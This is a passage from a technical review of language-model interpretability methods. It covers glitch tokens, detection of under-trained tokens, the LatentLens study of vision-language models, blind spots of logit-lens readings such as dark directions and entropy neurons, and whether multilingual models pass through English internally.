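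The strings also caused strange behaviour. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 responded to some of the strings with evasions or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked that version to repeat every token in the vocabulary and tried the failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 problematic tokens, of which they classed about 133 as truly weird. The rest were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". OpenAI seemed to have fixed the behaviour in ChatGPT by mid-February 2023.

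In a more controlled test, Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models a few examples of a string and its copy, followed by a new string to copy. The small GPT-2 copied 21 percent of 85 odd tokens, GPT-J 20 percent and the largest GPT-2 51 percent. For random English words, the rates were 82, 100 and 98 percent. The largest GPT-2, in which the odd tokens lay far from the average, copied them most often. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that distance from the average and copying success were connected, but three models are too few to establish this.

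The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the text used to train the model. Developers build the tokenizer first, often on different data. Readers of the original post traced several of the strings to usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. These names could have been common enough in the tokenizer's data to become tokens but almost absent from the model's training data.

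Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this accident into a systematic search. They reversed the usual procedure by taking a reference point that they knew to be meaningless and ranking the whole vocabulary by closeness to it. Most tokenizers include some tokens that never occur in text, such as placeholders reserved for later use. If t₁ to tₙ are the output vectors of these tokens, the reference point is their average:

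u = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

A token may be under-trained if its output vector has a high cosine similarity to u. At every training step, the model scores every token, and training lowers the scores of those that are not the correct answer. Tokens that are never correct all receive similar updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. The odd tokens in GPT-2, which uses one table for input and output, fit this description. In the largest model, the twenty tokens farthest from the average were all between 3.32 and 3.34 away from it.

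In models with separate tables, Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by a simpler sign, the length of their input vectors, which requires no list of known unused tokens. If a token never appears in the training text, its input vector receives no updates except weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its initial value, which is usually small.

They took the top 2 percent of candidates in each model and tested whether the model could produce them, using prompts that repeated the token so that a normal token would be very likely to come next. They counted a candidate as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent every time. They confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in the largest GPT-2, 556 of 2,540 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 of 5,117 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. In GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, they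 confirmed 200 of 999, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2. They confirmed only 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training data.

For the open model OLMo, Land and Bartolo could also compare their rankings with the number of times each token occurred in training. The two correlated strongly, from tokens that never occurred in training to very common ones. When they ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed to reach 1 percent, and the rankings had already placed 175 of these among the top 2 percent of candidates. Few readings of a vector have been compared so directly with a known fact about the model, but this one concerns how much training a token received, not what its vector means.

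A list of nearest neighbours full of strings like " SolidGoldMagikarp" probably reflects the reference set more than the activation. One can remove such tokens from the reference set before searching.

### Activations in context

An embedding matrix has a single row for "stories", whether the word means tales or the floors of a building. Researchers can instead build the reference set from activations recorded while the model reads real sentences, labelling each activation with its token and sentence. The same word then has many vectors, each reflecting its context. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the nearest neighbour of a piece of an image showing a building was the activation of "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, and the caption shows that the word means floors.

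Because attention only moves information forward, the activation at "bank" is identical in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of the state", but it can differ in "the river bank". To separate word senses this way, a researcher needs sentences in which the words that indicate the sense come before the ambiguous word. Krojer and colleagues cite several earlier studies of word senses in such vectors, including one by Eyal and colleagues (2022), who also built a large index of word vectors linked to the sentences they came from. The building example shows that a neighbour can identify a word's sense, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

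### LatentLens

The most extensive test of activations as a reference set is the main experiment in *LATENTLENS*, the paper that gave the method its name. It concerns vision-language models, which usually have three parts. An image encoder divides a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. A connector, which can be a very small network, converts these vectors to the size and form that the language model expects. The language model then processes them together with the text tokens. Krojer and colleagues wanted to know whether the vectors for image patches resemble those for words inside the language model.

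The study covered fifteen models. Nine were built for the study by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In these nine, only the connector was trained, on writing captions. The language model stayed unchanged, so it had never learned to process images. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

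They built the reference set by running 2.99 million short captions from the Visual Genome collection through each language model. They stored activations from eight layers, keeping at most twenty per vocabulary token at each layer. This took about two hours of GPU time, or thirteen hours including building the index, and used about 26 gigabytes of storage. To read a patch, they searched all eight layers at once for the five activations with the highest cosine similarity to it, so the patch and its neighbour could come from different layers.

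GPT-5 judged whether each patch was interpretable. It received the picture, with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, and the five words that a method had returned. A word counted as related to the patch if it named something visible in the box, described a more abstract idea connected with something in the box, or named something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 called the patch interpretable if at least one of the five words was related to it.

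Averaged over all models and tested layers, 68 percent of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 percent with neighbours in the input table and 24 percent with the logit lens. The gap varied by layer and model. In the nine models with untouched language models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60 and 85 percent at every layer. The logit lens was below 25 percent in the lower layers of all nine but reached 60 to 80 percent in the late layers of those built on OLMo. Among the existing models, LatentLens ranged from 86 percent for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

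Some of the logit lens's apparent failures are plausible predictions of the next word. In an image that contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for the patch with the word, and the logit lens returned "potato". The unembedding matrix scores possible next tokens, and "couch potato" is a common phrase. A judge who compares "potato" with the picture will mark it wrong.

Surprisingly, patches that had just entered the language model were usually closest to activations from the middle of the model rather than to the input vectors of words. With OLMo and SigLIP, for example, most neighbours of patches at the input came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the image encoder and connector have already combined each patch with its context, which the language model does for words in its first layers. Consistent with this, patch vectors changed much less than word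 vectors as they passed through the untouched language models, often keeping a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their starting point until the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues also looked for a few extreme dimensions that might have distorted the cosine similarities and found no systematic sign of them, though anisotropy that differs between layers could still favour some layers over others.

Even the nearest neighbours were not very similar to the patches. At layer 16 of several models, the patches fell into two groups, with similarities to the best neighbour of around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. Adding closer references could also change the best match. For twenty patches, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on the closest captions and kept those whose activations were most similar to the patch. After six rounds, the similarity had risen for 17 patches, by 0.017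 on average over all twenty, and the top word had changed for 7. One patch's best match changed from "dried beef" on a sign to "assorted meats" on a placard. Even so, the share of patches that were interpretable depended little on the number of references. In a test on three models, it was 72 percent with the full set of stored activations, 67 percent with a random 1 percent of them, and 58 percent with 0.1 percent.

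### A replication with blank neighbours

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt LatentLens for four models: Qwen3-VL in two sizes, Molmo2-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They used the original captions and judge but took one patch from each of a hundred new images. Krojer also co-wrote the original LatentLens paper, so the replication is not independent.

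A small fraction of the nearest neighbours, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, were whitespace tokens, which had high cosine similarity to the patch but no content that could describe it. To avoid them, the researchers retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that were not blank. This is a reasonable fix, but it relies on blanks being easy to recognise as meaningless. If an irrelevant word such as "white" came up for the same geometric reason, no one would notice, and the judge would accept it for many pictures.

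Feucht and colleagues also compared LatentLens with their own method, the verbalization lens. They identified the attention heads that a model uses to transcribe written words in an image and added up those heads' weight matrices. They then multiplied each patch's activation by the summed matrix and applied the ordinary logit lens to the result. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the judge's scores averaged 40.5 percentage points higher for this method than for LatentLens. On the other models, the two methods scored about the same. So the patches in LLaVA-NeXT-34B apparently did contain readable content, and LatentLens had missed much of it.

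Findings from the verbalization lens also cast doubt on one explanation for the logit lens's poor results. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report that logit-lens maps of images often work badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that information about an object leaks from its patches to the text positions as the model runs. In the related Qwen3-VL models, however, Feucht and colleagues could detect objects from the patch vectors at every layer, including layer 0, after applying the extra matrix. In those models, at least, much of the information was in the patches, in a form that does not line up with the unembedding matrix.

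### What a judge's verdict establishes

A language model's opinion is a convenient measure, and Krojer and colleagues checked it against human opinions on 1,020 cases spread over the three methods. The humans and GPT-5 agreed in 84.4 percent of them. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

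With observed agreement of 84.4 percent, the reported kappa of 0.68 implies chance agreement of about 51 percent, since (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) is 0.68. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so GPT-5 is a fair substitute for these particular humans. But the humans were the paper's authors, an average of 1.8 per case, and they applied the same generous standard. The check supports the way GPT-5 applies that standard, but it doesn't test whether the standard is a good one.

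Two other results from the paper indicate how generous the judge is. When Krojer and colleagues tested a connector after only a hundred training steps, when it had learned almost nothing, 12 percent of its patches still counted as interpretable. They also trained a connector on a different task, in which the model only had to say whether an object was in the top or bottom half of a picture. The share of interpretable patches fell from its usual 72 percent to 38 percent, and the words the judge accepted were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Words that would suit almost any photograph can therefore produce a higher score than LatentLens achieved on the two weakest existing models. The 68 percent average is well above this, but some of it probably comes from such words.

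LatentLens may also benefit from using captions as references. Every label it can return comes from a description of a picture, whereas the input and output tables contain thousands of code fragments and pieces of words. The researchers also completed the fragments that LatentLens returned, so if it matched one piece of "belfry", the judge saw the whole word. They could do this because they had the sentence around each fragment, which the other two methods lack. One could measure the advantage by limiting the input table to tokens that occur in the captions. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the verbalization lens ranks a model's entire vocabulary, including code, and still performed as well as LatentLens.

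A plausible readout is not necessarily stable. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector from a different random starting point, the share of interpretable patches barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of a patch's five nearest tokens stayed the same. Retraining changes the vectors themselves, so this does not make the search unreliable. However, the judge can evidently approve many different lists for the same patch, so its approval is weak evidence for any particular word on a list.

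Interpretable patches do not guarantee good captions. The models with the DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable patches as the others, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for those with CLIP or SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues note as a limitation that they did not study whether the content they read from the patches affects what the models go on to do.

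## What the mathematics of the projection leaves out

Feucht and colleagues found content in image patches that the ordinary logit lens missed. Simple algebra shows which kinds of content a projection onto the vocabulary will miss in any model.

### The part of a logit that is already there

Let h again be the activation at some layer, F the sum of everything the remaining layers will add to it, and s the number by which the final normalisation divides h + F. If we fold the learned factors into the unembedding matrix W_U, the model's final logits are

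W_U(h + F) / s = W_U h / s + W_U F / s

The logit lens gives only the first term, and it divides by the root mean square of h instead of s. In the earlier three-token model, "Paris" and "Rome" had equal first terms before the last layer, and the second term broke the tie.

The later layers compute F from h (and from the activations at earlier positions) with their own weights, so they can respond to parts of h that have no effect on any token's score. Suppose the toy activations have a fourth entry, and every token's output vector has a zero there. The lens still shows "Paris" and "Rome" tied when applied to (2, 2, 1, 3). The next layer contains a neuron with the input vector (0, 0, 0, 1) that passes on only positive values. It responds with strength 3 and adds 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0). The activation is now (5, 2, 1, 3), and "Paris" has a probability of 60 percent. If the fourth entry had been −3,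 the lens would have given the same reading before this layer, but the neuron would have added nothing and the tie would have remained.

Attention also lets a model use this kind of information at other positions. To continue a repeated phrase, a model has to find where the phrase occurred before, and a record such as "the token before this one was 'say'" can help it do so without promoting any word. A readout can also miss content for two reasons unrelated to blind directions. A concept spelled with several tokens has no single row in the matrix, and earlier layers may use different coordinates from the last one.

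### Directions with little effect on the scores

Some components of an activation cannot affect the prediction directly. Since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a component that adds the same amount to every logit cancels out. In the three-token model, (1, 1, 1) is such a direction. LayerNorm also removes any component whose entries are all equal, because it subtracts the mean before the activation reaches the matrix.

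Other directions do change the logits, but only slightly. For any matrix, one can find a set of directions at right angles to each other that the matrix turns into patterns of logits that are also at right angles to each other. A step of length 1 along one of these directions changes the list of logits by a vector whose length is that direction's singular value, σ. If an activation has components c₁ to cₙ along these directions, then by Pythagoras its logits form a vector of length

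√(σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + … + σₙ²cₙ²)

A component of length 10 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 therefore changes the logits by a vector of length only 0.1. Spread over 50,000 tokens, that is typically about 0.0004 per token. Even if the whole change fell on two tokens, raising one logit by 0.07 and lowering the other by the same amount, the odds of one token relative to the other would change by 15 percent.

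Some trained models have unembedding matrices with singular values close to zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values in GPT-2 small drop sharply around the 755th of 768. This surprised them because the matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257, so it doesn't need to lose any directions. In many other models, the weakest directions are only weaker than average. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In the bottom 5 percent of directions, the mean squared singular value was 0.31 to 0.41 of the overall mean, so the matrix amplifies a typical direction in that group about 0.6 times as much as a typical direction overall.

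Xu also tested whether a small change in the logits means a small change in the prediction. He took the final activation for 1,024 web texts and replaced its component in the bottom 5 percent of directions with the average from other texts. For comparison, he made random changes of the same length. The changes in the bottom directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The top token changed in 25 to 48 percent of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

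The length of a change in the logits counts every token equally, and nearly all tokens are implausible continuations of a given text. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass". Xu found that the bottom directions carry an unusually large share of the differences between the two leading tokens, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. In the median text, the change in the bottom directions harmed the prediction about as much as a random change did, but a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

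*HARP* (2025) proposes a hallucination detector that splits an activation into a "semantic" part, which the unembedding matrix reads, and a "reasoning" part, which it filters out. According to Xu, that work found that top-token rankings held up when the filtered part was removed. When he repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in only 47 percent of texts, compared with 68 percent for random removals. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but we cannot assume that the weakest 5 percent of directions have no direct effect. The algebra also gives no reason to call them "reasoning", since they could hold any kind of content.

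### Dark directions and attention sinks

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, calls this bottom 5 percent "dark", by analogy with dark matter. He suspected that models might use these directions to track long-range features of a text without disturbing the next prediction. In LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, he found that some components were well suited to writing to these directions, and he tested whether the model depended on what they wrote.

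He sorted the directions into twenty bands by singular value, removed the lowest bands from the activations after a chosen layer, and measured the model's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) on 405 English prompts. Removing dark components after an early layer raised the loss far more than removing randomly chosen directions. In one example, he gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt about grizzly bears and, after layer 3, removed the directions that were weakest in both the input and output tables. The model produced a string of letters and numbers. When he removed a tenth of the directions but kept the dark ones, it wrote a coherent passage about bears.

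An attention head distributes weights over the current and earlier tokens, and the weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to move. Models learn to put the surplus weight on a token where it does little harm, called an attention sink, which is usually the marker at the start of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block of layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector at this position, and heads in later layers use it as their sink. The last few layers erase the vector and replace it with one that encodes the model's prediction for the first word. Until then, a lens reading at this position still lists words, but they reveal almost nothing about the vector's function.

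Cancedda checked this by exchanging the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. Because the first token is the same in every text and cannot receive information from later ones, the exchange left its activation intact and disturbed all the others. The sharp penalty for interfering with the dark band disappeared, but it came back when he filtered only the first token. Removing many other weak directions did little harm. When he removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12 but kept the dark band, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. He concluded that the dark directions serve mainly to support attention sinks, though he studied only one family of models, before instruction tuning.

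*Attention Sinks* (2025) suggests that heads use a "catch, tag, release" mechanism to copy an unusual feature from an attention sink to the tokens that attend to it. The copied feature acts as a tag, and in deep layers the tokens cluster by the sink they attended to earlier. A later layer can use such a tag to sort the tokens even if the tag doesn't correspond to any word.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token unchanged in all their experiments, so any effects had to come from dark components at other tokens. They gave two models the same 64 random tokens twice in a row, a repetition that models normally copy almost perfectly. Swapping dark components between sequences over four consecutive layers reduced Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy nearly to zero when the first of the four was anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's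 accuracy fell much less. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the spectrum, using enough directions to damage ordinary prediction by the same amount. This left Qwen's copying largely intact.

They also used passages that contradict well-known facts and measured how often the model's output favoured the passage's answer over the one learned in training. Shuffling the dark components among positions in layers 20 to 23 lowered this rate from 88 to 22 percent in Qwen and from 83 to 65 percent in Llama. The control rates were 81 percent in Qwen and 87 percent in Llama. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage hardly changed. Some of the effect may be direct, since Xu found that these directions help separate the leading candidates in the final activation. But a purely direct effect would probably have lowered accuracy on the factual questions too.

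These results need not contradict Cancedda's. He measured average loss on ordinary text, which depends much less on copying from the context, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that average loss changed little in most layers. But the two models they tested differ considerably, so a third model may not depend on dark components as heavily as Qwen3-8B does.

### Components that change only the confidence

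A component that has no effect on any token's score before normalisation still makes the activation longer, and normalisation divides by a number proportional to this length. Let a be the visible part of an activation and b an invisible part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the length of their sum is

‖a + b‖ = √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

If b is as long as a, the total is √2 times the length of a, so every logit shrinks by a factor of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If b is three times as long as a, the factor is 1/√10, or about 0.32. (This holds for RMSNorm. LayerNorm behaves similarly, but its learned shift does not shrink.) Applied to the earlier example in which "Paris" scored 15, "Lyon" 12 and "the" 11, this gives:

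| Length of the invisible part | Factor | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| same as the visible part | 0.71 | 84.8% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| three times the visible part | 0.32 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 16.9% |

The tokens keep their ranking, but the model becomes much less confident. A researcher who projects b separately, with the scale held fixed, would conclude that b contributes nothing.

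Stolfo and colleagues showed that language models use this mechanism. Earlier researchers had noticed that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, called entropy neurons, had unusually long output vectors but changed all logits by nearly the same amount. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so training would not have preserved these neurons unless they were useful.

To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of text. They did this once with the normalisation recalculated as usual and once with its scale held at the original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons. For some of the six, holding the scale fixed removed all but a small fraction of the effect. All six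 wrote almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions that GPT-2's unembedding matrix barely amplifies.

They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. Xu summarises their measurements as showing that about 80 percent of the neurons' effect comes through the scale in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40 percent in Pythia. When a model continues a repeated passage, entropy neurons make its predictions less confident, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. The top-token lists that Geva and colleagues used to label neurons would help little here, because these neurons matter for the length they add to the vector.

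*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) uses fine-tuning to remove the normalisation from every GPT-2 model, with only a small increase in loss (0.03 for the largest). The entropy neurons in the resulting models were inactive, as one would expect if they work through the normalisation. Each component's direct contribution to the logits could also be calculated exactly, without holding the normalisation scale fixed.

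*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the weak directions of the unembedding matrix. Removing some of these features changed the entropy of the output much more than removing random features did. The effect was largest for one feature, and a follow-up test suggested that this feature also works through the normalisation. Removing others had a negligible effect, so a feature can align with these directions without controlling the model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so differences in these neurons are unlikely to explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

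Entropy neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases in which a text contradicts what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons changed whether the model relied on the text or on its training, and did so more often than disabling any of 100 random sets of neurons. Rescaling all the logits equally cannot change which token ranks first, so these changes must have another cause, perhaps the part of the neurons' effect that remains when the scale is fixed.

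### Why probabilities at different layers are not on one scale

The lens normalises every activation separately, so the same visible content can receive different probabilities at different layers. In the table above, the probability of "Paris" rises from 59.9 to 93.6 percent if a layer removes the invisible part. A plot of lens probabilities would show a sharp increase, although the evidence for "Paris" had not changed. Something like this could happen in the last layers of a real model if they remove vectors that earlier layers had used.

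The readings are also biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probability for each token over many positions and comparing the result with the model's average final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. Some tokens therefore get too much probability at a given layer regardless of the text, and when their probability falls in later layers, the cause may be the correction of this bias rather than the context. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues warn against interpreting a sequence of lens readings as a belief that the model updates as new evidence arrives.

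*Entropy-Lens* (2025) compares readings across layers. It interprets a rise in entropy as the model considering more candidates and a fall as the model discarding some. It defines candidates as the top tokens that together hold 60 percent of the probability. In support of this interpretation, it reports that changes in entropy correlate with changes in the number of candidates, and that neighbouring layers share many candidates. The overlap is evidence that the rankings are fairly stable. The correlation is weaker evidence, because rescaling the logits changes entropy and the number of candidates together. In the table, "Paris" alone exceeds 60 percent in the first two rows, but in the third it falls just short, so "Lyon" also becomes a candidate.

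A uniform rescaling cannot reverse the order of two tokens, so ranks are safer than probabilities for comparing layers. Ranks can still change because of the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. Comparing the same layer across different texts avoids much of this problem, since most of the bias is the same in each text.

### Reading the matrix itself

The singular directions also help explain why readouts so often contain commas, articles and other common tokens. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to text embeddings from three language models. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search engines compare these vectors to find similar texts. When the test passage was nostalgebraist's remarks on what the lens can show, the top tokens were mostly frequent words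 with little connection to the passage.

To find where these words come from, they constructed an artificial "average" activation whose logits match token frequencies in a large body of text. They then removed its component along each singular direction in turn and recorded how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The changes were largest for the directions that the matrix amplifies most and those it amplifies least.

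The construction partly explains the surprising result for the weak end. Producing the required logits means dividing by the singular values, so the artificial activation has very large components along the directions where the matrix is weak. The experiment therefore shows that the weak directions match the pattern of token frequencies, but real activations might still have only small components along them. Xu's measurements suggest that these components are substantial. In the last layers of his ten models, the weakest 5 percent of directions held on average between 1.5 and 6.6 times their proportional share of the variation between activations. He also found that pairs of frequent tokens differ along these directions far more than random pairs do.

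Wu and colleagues then removed both ends of the spectrum from real embeddings. This improved performance on a standard collection of embedding tasks by up to 14.1 percent, without any training. The frequent tokens had apparently been masking more specific content, so a vector may contain more than the common words that fill its lens readout.

One can also read the singular directions without running the model. Each direction corresponds to a pattern of logits over the whole vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the twenty highest-scoring tokens in each of the thirty strongest patterns. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the strongest pattern favoured punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", and another favoured software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens in two of the thirty patterns, including the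 strongest, were English words printed with the long s that typesetters used before the nineteenth century. In several of the Qwen2.5-1.5B patterns, the top tokens were Korean characters.

Miyashita takes these lists as evidence about the training data, for instance that Gemma's included many old books. But Land and Bartolo found that tokens that are almost never the correct answer end up with similar output vectors, so odd spellings may cluster tightly partly because they were rare in the training data. The mathematics also does not determine the sign of a singular direction. Reversing a direction and its pattern together gives an equally valid result, in which the lowest-scoring tokens become the highest. A list of the highest-scoring tokens therefore shows only one end of the pattern, chosen arbitrarily.

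Miyashita also compares models before and after instruction tuning. Gemma's patterns were almost identical, while several of Qwen's had changed from brackets and punctuation to words in various languages. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are fairly close together, from 22.9 down to 14.3. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can mix their directions, so some of the apparent reorganisation may reflect only a small change. The analysis covers only the thirty strongest directions, so it leaves out the weak end of the spectrum, where the lens is most likely to miss something.

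### What must become visible before the output

Supporters of the lens can reply that any hidden content that affects the next token must appear as a difference between logits by the end of the last layer, because F is then zero and only those differences matter. In LLaMA-2, for example, the last layers replace the sink vector with a prediction.

This reply is correct, and it means that readings from the last few layers at the final position are fairly trustworthy descriptions of what the model is about to output. But the hidden content becomes visible only through its effect, which can look quite different from the content itself. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It may compute "Texas" in a middle layer, in a form that only later layers can use, and convert it directly into a higher score for "Austin", so "Texas" need not rank highly at any layer.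 Likewise, an entropy neuron's effect appears in the output only as a flatter distribution, which doesn't indicate the cause.

The reply also applies only to the position where the model is making its prediction. Later tokens can use attention in any layer to pick up content stored at an earlier position, so that content doesn't have to become a token score there. The dark components that Qwen3-8B relied on for copying may be of this kind. If a word is missing from every reading at such a position, the model may still have computed it and used it elsewhere.

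## What layer-by-layer readings have been taken to show

In many studies, researchers run the logit lens over hundreds of prompts, average the readings at each layer, and infer from the averages how the model arrives at its answers. A pattern that holds over hundreds of prompts is unlikely to be a quirk of one text, but averaging does not remove a bias that affects every reading the same way.

### Do multilingual models pass through English?

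Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, was trained on text that was 89.7 percent English and only 0.13 percent Chinese, yet it can handle Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether it does so by working in English internally. They needed prompts where the next word was obvious and clearly belonged to one language, so they collected 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. In the translation task, the model saw four words with their translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as the French "fleur" into the Chinese 花 ("flower"). In two other tasks, it repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers applied the lens at the last position of each prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English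 counterpart.

The translation and gap-filling tasks gave similar results in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70. German, French and Russian showed the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is due to tokenisation, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13 percent of the Russian ones. Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because Estonian behaved like Chinese in this task even though only one of its 99 words was a single token.

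Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language but happen to lie closer to English tokens. This is an alternative to the view that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. A small example shows how such concepts could produce the same readings. In it, activations have two entries, the first for language and the second for the concept of a flower. The output vector of "flower" is (−1, 2) and that of 花 is (1, 1). A middle-layer activation of (0, 3) contains the concept and nothing about language. Leaving normalisation aside, it gives "flower" a logit of 6 and 花 a logit of 3. If a later layer adds (4, 0), the logits become 2 and 7. English leads at first only because its vector has a larger concept entry, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English.

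In support of this, Wendler and colleagues measured how much of an activation points towards the output vectors. They averaged the squared cosine similarity between the activation and every token's output vector, divided this by the same average among the output vectors themselves, and took the square root. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the result stayed at around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent. In the layers where English dominated the readout, most of the activation therefore had little to do with any token's score. But a model that did translate into English could also carry a lot of other information in the same vector. The readings show that the English word outscores the Chinese one in these layers, which fits both interpretations.

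Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt, can help decide between them. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a version that Dumas and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model translates a single word, such as the Spanish "molino" (mill), into English, and the researchers insert activations from a prompt about a different word. If the middle layers store the concept separately from the language, the model should output the word for the new concept in the original prompt's target language. According to *LangFIR* (2026), Dumas and colleagues found that patching could separate language from concept. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, summarise the finding as language-neutral concepts that are still aligned with English. This is close to what Wendler and colleagues had proposed.

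In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find out at which layers language and content appear, working mainly with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They took two prompts for translating the same sentence, one that the model handles well and one that it handles badly. One layer at a time, they copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the same position of the second. As controls, they inserted activations from unrelated sentences and activations averaged over many sentences.

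In the six comparisons where the better prompt asked for English, patching before layer 15 did almost nothing, and patching at layer 16 largely switched the output to English. An activation from an unrelated sentence caused this switch just as well as one from the matching sentence, and both raised the overlap with the correct English translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unpatched output. From layer 17, the matching sentence did better. A reading-comprehension test with four answer options showed more clearly where content arrived. Accuracy with the matching activation was 22 percent at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with unrelated ones never rose much above the chance level of 25 percent. Specific target languages other than English were settled only at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer report the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

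The switch to English is not surprising by itself, since the inserted activations came from prompts that asked for English. The evidence that English is a default is the gap of eight layers before other languages could be transferred. There does seem to be an English stage, then, and it affects what the model writes. But at the position they patched, the English signal came before the content, which is not what one would expect if the model first found an English word and then translated it. (The content may have been present earlier at other positions, such as those of the source sentence.)

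### Latin letters and programming languages

Something similar happens between writing systems. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models transliterate words, or rewrite them in another script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40. These are pieces of the word's Latin spelling, although neither the input nor the output used Latin letters. They then counted how often such a piece ranked first with a probability above 10 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened regularly in the upper layers for all five target scripts, and four other models showed the same pattern.

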